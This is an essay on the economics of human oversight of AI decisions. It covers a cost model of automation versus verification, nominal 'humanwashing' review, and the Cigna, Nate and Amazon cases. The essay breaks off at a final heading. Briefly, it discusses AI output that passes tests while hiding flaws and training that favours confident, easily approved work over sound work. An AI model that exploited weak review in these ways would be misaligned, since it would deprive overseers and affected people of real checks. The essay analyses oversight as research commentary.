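Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu turn the argument into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the model as a race between the cost of automation, which is falling rapidly, and the cost of human verification, which limits of biology and time keep from falling.

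Every task in the model has both costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A = H / (K_C · (A + K_IP))

H is the complexity of the task, or its "information entropy", which is roughly how many different things a system has to measure to get the task right. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is knowledge that a company keeps to itself, such as its records of unusual cases. Doubling either the computing power or the total knowledge halves c_A, the cost of automating the task. A company automates the task when c_A is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

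The cost to verify the result is

c_H = w · t_fb / S_nm

Here t_fb is the feedback latency, the time before anyone can see whether the result was right. S_nm is human experience, especially of cases that no metric covers ("nm" stands for non-measurable). The formula divides t_fb by S_nm because experienced reviewers can often tell how a decision will turn out without waiting. The wage w is now the reviewer's. A check is affordable when c_H is below B, the most that the company will spend on it. In the decision rule, c_H corresponds to k and B to the average loss that a review prevents.

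A bank might use software to convert customers' addresses into the format another program needs, and to decide on five-year business loans. The other program rejects a wrongly formatted address within a second, but a mistake in a loan decision may not show until the loan's last year. Five years contain about 10,000 working hours, or 36 million seconds, so in the model, the loan decision is 36 million times as expensive to verify as the address for reviewers with the same wage and experience. At $40 an hour, and before experience shortens the wait, verification costs about one cent for the address and $400,000 for the loan.

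A credit officer might need an hour to read a loan file, and no bank would pay $400,000 for that check. Catalini and his coauthors argue that an expert's fee covers more than inspection time, because whoever approves a decision is responsible until the outcome is known. That is reasonable for their example of a venture capital partner, whose own money and reputation depend on the result. It applies poorly to a salaried reviewer, who earns the same wage either way and may have left before the loan goes bad. For most companies, slow feedback matters instead because reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, which makes it hard to measure or improve the share of errors they catch, and because the company doesn't pay for an error until much later.

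The two costs divide all tasks into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it (c_H < B) | Checking costs too much (c_H ≥ B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate (c_A < w)** | Safe industrial zone: software does the work and people check it, as with address conversion | Runaway risk zone: software does the work without adequate checks, as the model suggests for long loans |
| **Expensive to automate (c_A ≥ w)** | Artisan zone: people do the work and others can easily judge it, as with mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and others struggle to judge it, as with choosing a company's strategy |

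More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and loss of human experience moves them from the left column to the right. If both happen, tasks collect in the top-right cell, the runaway risk zone.

### Why leaving decisions unchecked can pay

Suppose a person can make a decision for $10 and software can make it for $0.10. The software is wrong 2% of the time, and each error does $400 of harm, of which the company bears $40. Having a person check the software's decision takes 7.5 minutes and costs $5. For simplicity, people in this example make no mistakes when deciding or reviewing.

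| Method | Cost to the company per decision | Cost to everyone per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Software decides and a person checks | $5.10 | $5.10 |
| Software decides unchecked | $0.90 | $8.10 |

Unchecked software is the company's best option, even though checked software is best for society. A rival that kept the check would pay $4.20 more per decision, which is the competitive disadvantage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The disadvantage would disappear if the company bore at least $250 of the $400, because the check would then save at least as much as it costs.

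The price of the software does not affect the $4.20. If the software cost one cent per decision instead of ten, both automated options would cost nine cents less and the gap between them would stay the same. Cheaper automation increases the number of tasks where a company faces this choice, but the decision rule does not include the price of the software.

Catalini and his coauthors also let the company choose its checking budget. The company weighs the cost of checking against what unverified harm would cost it in liability, insurance or a damaged reputation. The best budget rises with the cost of that harm and with the number of AI agents at work, and falls as the agents become more trustworthy. If the company pays almost nothing for failures, the budget shrinks to the minimum. They therefore expect companies to keep hiring experts in fields like health care, financial services and defense,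 where liability is high or regulators are strict, and to do without them where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak. Their prediction is narrower than that of Kulveit and colleagues.

Companies also have a reason to spend too little on verification, because others can use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge it produces. The company that does the work pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

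The model measures the resulting harm as

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of work that AI agents do, and is unrelated to the L of the decision rule. s_v is the share of that work that people can afford to check. τ (tau) is alignment, or how closely the agents do what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of agent work, a checkable share of 60% and a τ of 0.9, X_A is 40 units. If the agents' work doubles and the checkable share falls to 40%, X_A triples to 120. X_A is zero if the agents do exactly what people intended or if people can afford to check everything.

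The paper calls X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks sound on delivery. For example, code can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole, and it counts as useful output until the hole causes damage. The company bears some of the harm, so not all of X_A is an external cost. The formula does not account for sampling, although the paper predicts that companies will rely on it as volumes grow.

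### How the model runs out of reviewers

Making companies pay for errors would not save human oversight if they had nobody to hire. In the model, people gain experience by working and lose it over time:

change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d · S_nm

Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d, where T_m is the share of people's time spent on routine, measurable work, T_sim is the share spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. If people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year, experience settles at 6. If software takes over most of the routine work and T_m drops to a tenth, experience settles at 2. Each check then costs three times as much, assuming wages don't change.

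The paper calls this the missing junior loop, in which software does the simple work that would have trained future reviewers. Experience declines slowly, taking about seven years in the paper's example to fall halfway to its new level. A company that stops hiring juniors therefore saves their wages at once, while the shortage of reviewers comes much later. A company that keeps training juniors may lose them to a competitor that doesn't train its own, so each company has reason to leave the training to others.

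Experts also help automate their own work. When a senior reviewer corrects the software, the correction becomes training data, which lowers the cost of automating the task. An individual expert gains little by refusing, because another expert will do the work for the fee. This has been called the codifier's curse.

Alignment, written τ in the model, also declines. It rises with the time people spend steering and checking the agents, and falls as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply outgrows the share that people can afford to check. If people stop overseeing the agents while that gap exists, τ decays toward zero. This is a strong assumption, because a language model with fixed parameters does not change when people stop checking it. The decline would have to come from new versions trained on unchecked output, or from conditions that no longer resemble the training data.

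Proponents of this view consider the human in the loop unstable because these effects reinforce each other. More automation leaves less routine work, so reviewers gain less experience, which makes checks more expensive and rarer. Proponents do not regard collapse as inevitable. Simulated practice could replace the lost routine work, better monitoring tools could shorten feedback times, and stricter liability could raise checking budgets.

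The paper suggests that experts' pay may rise faster than their experience, so that a more experienced reviewer costs more per check despite being quicker. Under that wage formula, a loss of experience makes checks cheaper, whereas the missing junior loop requires it to make them more expensive. The two ideas would be compatible if pay rose because experts had become scarce, but pay in the formula depends only on experience.

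### The cost of automation in 2026

Catalini and his coauthors do not fit their model to data. Quantities such as H, S_nm and τ have no natural units, and the curves in their graphs are illustrations. The model can therefore show how competition might remove oversight, but not how soon or in how many industries.

There is good evidence that automation is getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Estimates vary with the test and the level of performance, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Computing power, the model's K_C, is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

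AI can also do longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure time horizons for the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and in the November 2026 update some abilities were still improving exponentially. Most of METR's tasks involve software. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction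 if the estimates of human working time were systematically wrong.

A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. A company that gave it such tasks would have many errors to catch, and each check could take hours. Longer horizons let companies automate more, but they don't show that work at the new limit is safe to leave unchecked.

Progress has been slower where success is hard to measure. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the model's central idea that tasks become automatable when someone can measure them. They also suggest that many of the tasks hardest to check are still in the pure tacit zone, where people do the work.

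AI also performs worse on everyday work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The cost of automation is falling, but for a company with messy records and unclear instructions, it is probably falling more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

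### The cost of checking

There is much less data on the cost of checking, and the most relevant figure concerns jobs. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. The figure comes from research, cited by Catalini and his coauthors, that measures employment among workers aged 22 to 25 relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assists people. This supports the first step of the missing junior loop, the loss of entry-level work. It doesn't show that reviewers have become scarcer or worse, and if the loop takes years to have its effect, it is too early to tell.

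Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, that testing agents thoroughly before release is too expensive for most deployers, and that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs. They base their position on earlier research and do not track what a check costs from year to year.

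Waymo's small remote staff suggests that the human time needed per decision can fall substantially, though part of that saving comes from staff not looking for errors the software doesn't detect.

### Checks that software can perform

Human checking stays scarce in the model partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a piece of code must pass, it counts as execution instead of verification. Human verification therefore means whatever machines cannot yet verify, so automating another check can never count as evidence against the bottleneck. A better test is whether the remaining human part is large and whether it is getting more expensive.

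Catalini expects the human role to shrink. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he dismisses most claims that taste or judgment will protect a profession from AI, and he predicts that machines will match people's ability to handle the unforeseen in less than a decade. If he is right, the shortage of human reviewers could be temporary in many fields, because software would take over much of the checking soon after taking over the work.

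The paper argues against automated checking on the grounds that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, so the measured error rate looks good while the same mistakes keep getting through. It represents this with a penalty factor, which it assumes to be much greater than 1 but does not estimate. The factor's size must depend on what information the checker has. Two copies of one model reading the same file will tend to miss the same things, but a program that compares an applicant's stated income with tax records uses information the first system lacked.

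Companies may still buy the cheaper AI check despite shared blind spots. In the refund example, full human review costs $0.60 a decision and saves $0.48, a net loss of $0.12. An AI check that caught only a tenth of the errors would save $0.08 a decision, so if it cost one cent, the company would come out $0.07 ahead.

### Errors that are expensive for the company

The argument fails where companies pay for most of their own errors. Catalini and his coauthors cite the property website Zillow as an early example of hidden risk from an automated system. Zillow used a pricing algorithm to buy houses for resale, and in 2021 it overpaid for many of them. Because it owned the houses, it bore the losses itself. It wrote off about $300 million in one quarter and announced that November that it was closing the home-buying business, though no regulator had ordered it to. The case partly supports Narayanan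 and Kapoor's prediction, because the company lost money on a badly controlled system and stopped using it. However, it gave up the business instead of hiring people to check the prices.

The example of the 2010 flash crash fits the model better. Automated trading helped drive American share prices down within minutes, and some of the losses fell on investors who had nothing to do with the algorithms.

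The bank's five-year loans show that slow feedback alone does not put human review of a decision at risk. If the software approves a bad loan of $50,000 and the borrower never repays it, the bank loses the money. If 2% of approvals go bad in this way, spending $40 on an hour of a credit officer's time for each loan pays for itself when the officer catches more than 4% of the bad ones. A rival that dismissed its officers would then save $40 a loan but lose more than that to bad loans, so competition gives the bank a good reason to keep reviewing approvals even though it waits years for the results. If the software refuses a sound business, however, the bank loses only the profit it would have made and never learns of the mistake. Competition therefore gives it very little reason to check refusals, even though the applicant may lose the business.

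## The view that markets reward only the appearance of oversight

A bank that reviews the loans it approves saves its own money. A company that makes decisions for other organizations, such as a firm that handles a retailer's refunds or an insurer that runs an employer's health plan, profits from careful review only if its customers pay more for it or stay longer. Customers can usually find out whether the company employs reviewers, but rarely what share of errors those reviewers catch. On this view, careful and nominal oversight therefore sell at the same price, and companies provide nominal oversight because it costs less.

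### A market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling. The average car gets worse, the price falls further, and more good cars leave the market.

The same can happen with human oversight. Suppose several vendors sell automated decisions with human review. A careful vendor spends $5 on each decision, mostly on a reviewer who reads the case. A nominal vendor spends $1, and its reviewer approves everything. A decision from the careful vendor is worth $8 to the buyer, because it is less likely to be wrong, and one from the nominal vendor is worth $3. If λ (lambda) is the share of vendors whose review is nominal, and buyers cannot tell the vendors apart, the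 most they will pay is

price = (1 − λ) · $8 + λ · $3

| Share of careful vendors | Highest price buyers will pay | Careful vendor's profit | Nominal vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.50 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 40% | $5.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| 30% | $4.50 | −$0.50 | $3.50 |
| None | $3.00 | n/a | $2.00 |

At any price, a careful vendor earns $4 more per decision by switching to nominal review. Once fewer than 40% of vendors are careful, the remaining careful vendors lose money and leave the market. Buyers then get only nominal review, which creates $2 of value per decision after costs, although careful review would have created $3.

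The example assumes that buyers never learn which kind of vendor they chose, and that nobody they trust can tell them. The first assumption fits oversight better than it fits cars. A driver finds out when the engine fails, but someone whose insurance claim is wrongly refused may never learn of the error.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers behave under such conditions. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer by themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers varied how many of the ten were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see about each system.

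Participants who had no information about quality adjusted far too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved with practice. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, participants without full information still handed over about a third of their decisions.

An accuracy label helped, even though a third of the lemons carried a good one. Participants delegated about as often as before but chose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The label was much less informative in that case, because only one in four systems with a good label was actually good, compared with seven in eight when there were three lemons. Full information,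 tested only with nine lemons, added about three correct decisions in every ten. Even then, participants delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

The experiment tests only the part of Akerlof's argument about buyers. It used simulated sellers and a fixed price, so no careful seller could be driven out. The product was also an AI system instead of a human reviewer. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been right, which an insurer's customers rarely do, so real buyers of oversight may learn even less. But the set of systems changed after every round, so no seller could earn a reputation.

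### What a nominal reviewer is worth to a company

A reviewer who catches no errors can still be useful to the company that employs them. Some laws exempt decisions in which a person takes part, and customers and officials may find that person's involvement reassuring.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. It finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, the policies still make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, and they let vendors and agency heads shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

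One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The court let judges consult the scores when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score may be used only where it changes nothing, there is no reason to use it. If it does change sentences, the safeguard is the judge's discretion, and Green cites evidence that judges often override such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. The court required a judge to be involved but did not ask for evidence that judges correct the program's errors.

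*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends Green's criticism to the way companies and commentators describe AI products. The term, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human in the loop without explaining what that person does. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "in the loop" invites this because it has two meanings. In a control loop, such as one for operating a robot remotely, a person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine, whereas a colleague who is "kept in the loop" only receives information. Customers may therefore think a reviewer can control the system when the reviewer is only informed about it. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. Their paper is a short conceptual argument and does not measure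 how common humanwashing is.

A nominal reviewer can also take the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. In an automated system, the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Early news coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mostly blamed human error. Operators had shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began.

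Elish opens with Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber, which had halved the crews of its test cars, was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been watching her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In the decision rule, a moral crumple zone lowers L, the company's private cost of an uncaught error. If having an employee to blame reduces the refund company's L from $40 to $30, the company saves $20,000 a month on 2,000 errors, even if the employee catches none of them. Real review also becomes less attractive, because catching 1,200 errors then saves $36,000 instead of $48,000. The effect is limited because employers generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. Uber also lost permission to test in Arizona despite the driver's role.

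### How careful reviewers become nominal ones

Oversight can also become nominal without anyone intending it. Because of automation bias, reviewers may miss a problem when the system raises no alert, or follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining a recommendation to reviewers does not reliably help either, and in some studies it made them trust wrong recommendations more.

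AI agents put further strain on reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person supervising an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished and has to authorize its steps. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers begin to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the accompanying loss of skill as an irony of automation, because people have to step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong, but automation has left them out of practice.

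Approval fatigue may also affect the agents. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, and developers treat approval as a sign of good work, training will favor that kind of output. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a product. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, early studies of AI users and users' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the plan is already running.

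If this view is right, the information problem begins inside the company. A manager can see that reviewers approved 10,000 actions last week, but not whether the reviewers read them, so a vendor might sell nominal review while believing it is careful.

### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An algorithm called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denials for the mismatches in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off on 50.

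A normal denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. PXDX made denials so cheap that the company could refuse claims it used to pay. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would block more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

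Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a proposed class action by patients, its lawyers said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

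The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process satisfied this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

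The ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because at that stage the judge had to accept most of the patients' allegations as true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PXDX. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

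If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, Cigna's doctors cannot have added much medical judgment. The denials may still have been correct, because a program can compare two codes correctly without a doctor's help. But the doctor's signature itself was valuable to Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

It is less clear what the buyers were paying for. The buyer is usually an employer, which often pays the claims itself and so saves money when Cigna refuses one. Patients rely on the doctor's review but could not see how long it took. One patient received a letter stating that PXDX had reviewed his claim, but he says he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's article.

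### Hidden people at Nate and Amazon

Other companies have been accused of the opposite, hiding people behind a claim of automation. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had said that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail site. The US Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center secretly completed the purchases by hand. Morris (2025), in *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app*, reports that people in Romania also handled orders.

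The indictment put Nate's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent", according to Digital Commerce 360's *Nate CEO charged with fraud* (2025). Saniger allegedly restricted access to internal dashboards and called the automation rate a trade secret. By then Nate had raised more than $50 million, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Fintech Founder Charged With Fraud*.

Nate's shoppers paid to receive their orders, which contractors could place as well as software could. Investors paid for a business that could grow without hiring, so every hidden worker was a cost to them. The contractors placed the orders themselves rather than checking software, so the case provides no evidence about the quality of oversight. But it does suggest that some buyers will pay for the absence of people, and that this absence is as hard to verify as a doctor's review.

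Amazon's Just Walk Out system is a more ambiguous case. Cameras and shelf sensors track what shoppers take, so they can leave a store without going through a checkout. The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. The report drew wide attention in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its large American grocery stores. Amazon called the report inaccurate and said the workers mainly labeled video to train the software. It said they confirmed purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software could not determine with confidence what the shopper had taken.

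If Amazon is right, it was using the kind of flagged review that saved the refund company money. If The Information is right, Just Walk Out was closer to an ordinary checkout with cashiers in another country. The difference would matter a great deal to a store that licensed the system to save on cashiers, because the system's future price depends on how much labor it needs. Shoppers had little reason to care, since they wanted a correct bill and a human check makes one more likely.

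### Signals that buyers can check

Akerlof's problem has a well-known answer, which is that careful sellers can prove their quality. If proof is cheap, the best seller will publish it. The second best must then do the same to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on, until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent is bad. In practice, the process often stops partway, because sellers publish flattering results and bury or delay the others. Erlei and colleagues review how such signals have worked in other markets:

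| Market | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Hygiene grades on display | Hygiene improved and customers moved to places with better grades |
| Health care | Public report cards | Patients' choices changed, but some providers selected patients to protect their scores |
| Health insurance | Published plan ratings | Enrollment shifted |
| Food | Nutrition labels | Voluntary labels came mainly from healthier products; mandatory ones shifted demand |
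| Market experiments | Certificates from a credible third party | Buyers paid considerably more for verified quality |

This is a fairly good record, especially for simple, mandatory signals. However, most of the evidence comes from relatively simple products whose quality buyers discover by using them. The health care result is a warning for oversight, because a company that had to publish its reviewers' catch rate could raise that rate by sending them easy cases.

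Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Vendor-commissioned audits of human oversight have the same weakness as the original Gujarat system.

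Published override rates are easy to produce but poor evidence of quality. In the refund example, reviewers who check all 100,000 decisions and catch 60% of the errors overturn 1,200 decisions, a rate of 1.2%. Reviewers who overturned 1.2% of decisions at random would produce the same rate, but they would correct only about 24 errors and turn about 1,176 correct decisions into wrong ones. Green notes that some official guidance treats reviewers who agree with the software too often as a sign that a decision is really automated. A company could raise its override rate to avoid that judgment without catching any more errors.

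Planting known errors among the cases is a better test, because it measures the catch rate directly. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the refund company planted 200 errors and reviewers caught 120, it would spend $120 on the reviews and could estimate the catch rate at 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job. The planted errors must also resemble real ones.

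A company can easily test how good its reviewers are by planting errors for them to catch. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge the reviewers without the company's cooperation. In the Cigna case, the company has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides still disagree about what its doctors did. Green wants public bodies to publish evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a large corporate customer could demand the same evidence in a contract.

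Being able to show quality will not help a careful vendor if buyers dislike what that quality requires of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't make them stop and think, even though such interruptions reduce overreliance on AI.

Repeat purchases can reward careful review without any certificate. In the vendor example, suppose half the vendors are careful and buyers discover quality after one purchase. The nominal vendor earns $4.50 once and loses the customer. The careful vendor earns $0.50 on the first sale and up to $3 on each later one, so it can be ahead by the third sale.

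How soon buyers can judge the quality of oversight depends on how many decisions they see. If an automated system gets 2% of decisions wrong and a careful vendor's reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 0.8% of its decisions are still wrong, compared with 2% for a vendor whose nominal review catches nothing. A retailer that thoroughly rechecked 2,000 decisions from each vendor would expect to find about 16 errors from the careful one and 40 from the nominal one, which is enough to tell them apart. A shopper who requests ten refunds over several years has an 82% chance of seeing no errors from the nominal vendor and a 92% chance of seeing none from the careful one. The retailer can therefore reward careful review, but the shopper has almost no way to recognize it.

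## The view that removing the human reviewer is often the better decision

Some legal scholars and economists doubt that careful human review usually makes decisions better. Reviewers miss many of the software's errors and also overturn correct decisions. If they add more errors than they remove, a company that stops paying them saves money and makes fewer mistakes. In that case, a market that favors such companies is working well, and shoppers who cannot recognize careful review do not lose out.

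### Where proponents would still keep people

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that people should have a right to demand automation, and organizations a duty to adopt it, wherever software outperforms people. She argues that in some cases the law should forbid a person to intervene. Lawmakers tend instead to require a human in the loop when the stakes are high. Lobel thinks they judge software by its failures without considering how often people fail at the same task. She compares software and people on accuracy, safety, how easily their failures can be traced, and how much they can improve. She would leave decisions to people where software is not better.

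Two of Lobel's examples come from transport. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel approves of the vetoes, partly because a driver who overrides the software might make the truck less safe. She also points out that airliners are allowed to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if the autopilot holds the altitude. But the crew still watches the instruments and can take over, so the rule changes their role from in the loop to on the loop without removing them.

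Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by software. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has failed at everything it was meant to do, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity. He proposes looking for other legal ways to support human agency because, in his view, putting humans in the loop is no longer enough.

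*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), from the German economic research institute ZEW, takes a more conditional position. It proposes testing human oversight separately for each high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test compares outcomes under oversight with those the software would have produced alone. Human oversight would remain where it prevents harm, and the law would limit or prohibit it elsewhere.

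Walter's test is the right one for a company that already has working software. Lobel mostly compares software with people, but such a company has to compare software plus a reviewer with software alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be worth having if the two make different mistakes and the reviewer knows when to intervene.

### Experiments on people who can overrule software

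Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 participants to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done on a math test. Participants could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers made the two recommendations nearly identical. Participants who had to accept the recommendation chose the model 66% of the time, and letting others adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

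The adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the loss was not statistically significant for recommendations from the model. More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors, and made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova note that these reviewers failed as an emergency brake. The participants were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, so low general ability is an unlikely explanation.

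Biermann, Horton and Walter ran an online experiment for ZEW in 2022 in which participants received algorithmic advice that was sometimes wrong. According to Walter, participants could not identify and improve the bad recommendations. A simple explanation of how a biased algorithm worked helped more of them notice the bias, but their decisions were no better on average, because people can know that advice is wrong without knowing the right answer. Feedback on past decisions made them better at both spotting bad advice and correcting it. A company can give reviewers that feedback when they check address formats, but it will struggle to do so when they assess five-year loans, because the outcomes may not be known for years.

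People also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. The writers might have lied to get more money from an insurer. Each account came with the verdict of a simulated lie detector. One version was right 89% of the time. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, fell from 0.90 to 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. They changed its verdicts most when it was confident that someone was lying, perhaps because they were reluctant to accuse anyone. When the detector was right only 54% of the time, their changes made no significant difference.

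*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

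The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human in the loop does.

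Vaccaro and colleagues think companies should combine people with AI by giving each different parts of a task, which only three of the experiments tried. They also found signs of gains in creative work, where people produce text or images instead of choosing between options. But most of the decisions in this report are choices between options, and AI has become far more accurate since 2023. If the pattern holds, human review now lowers accuracy in more tasks than it did then.

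### Results with newer language models

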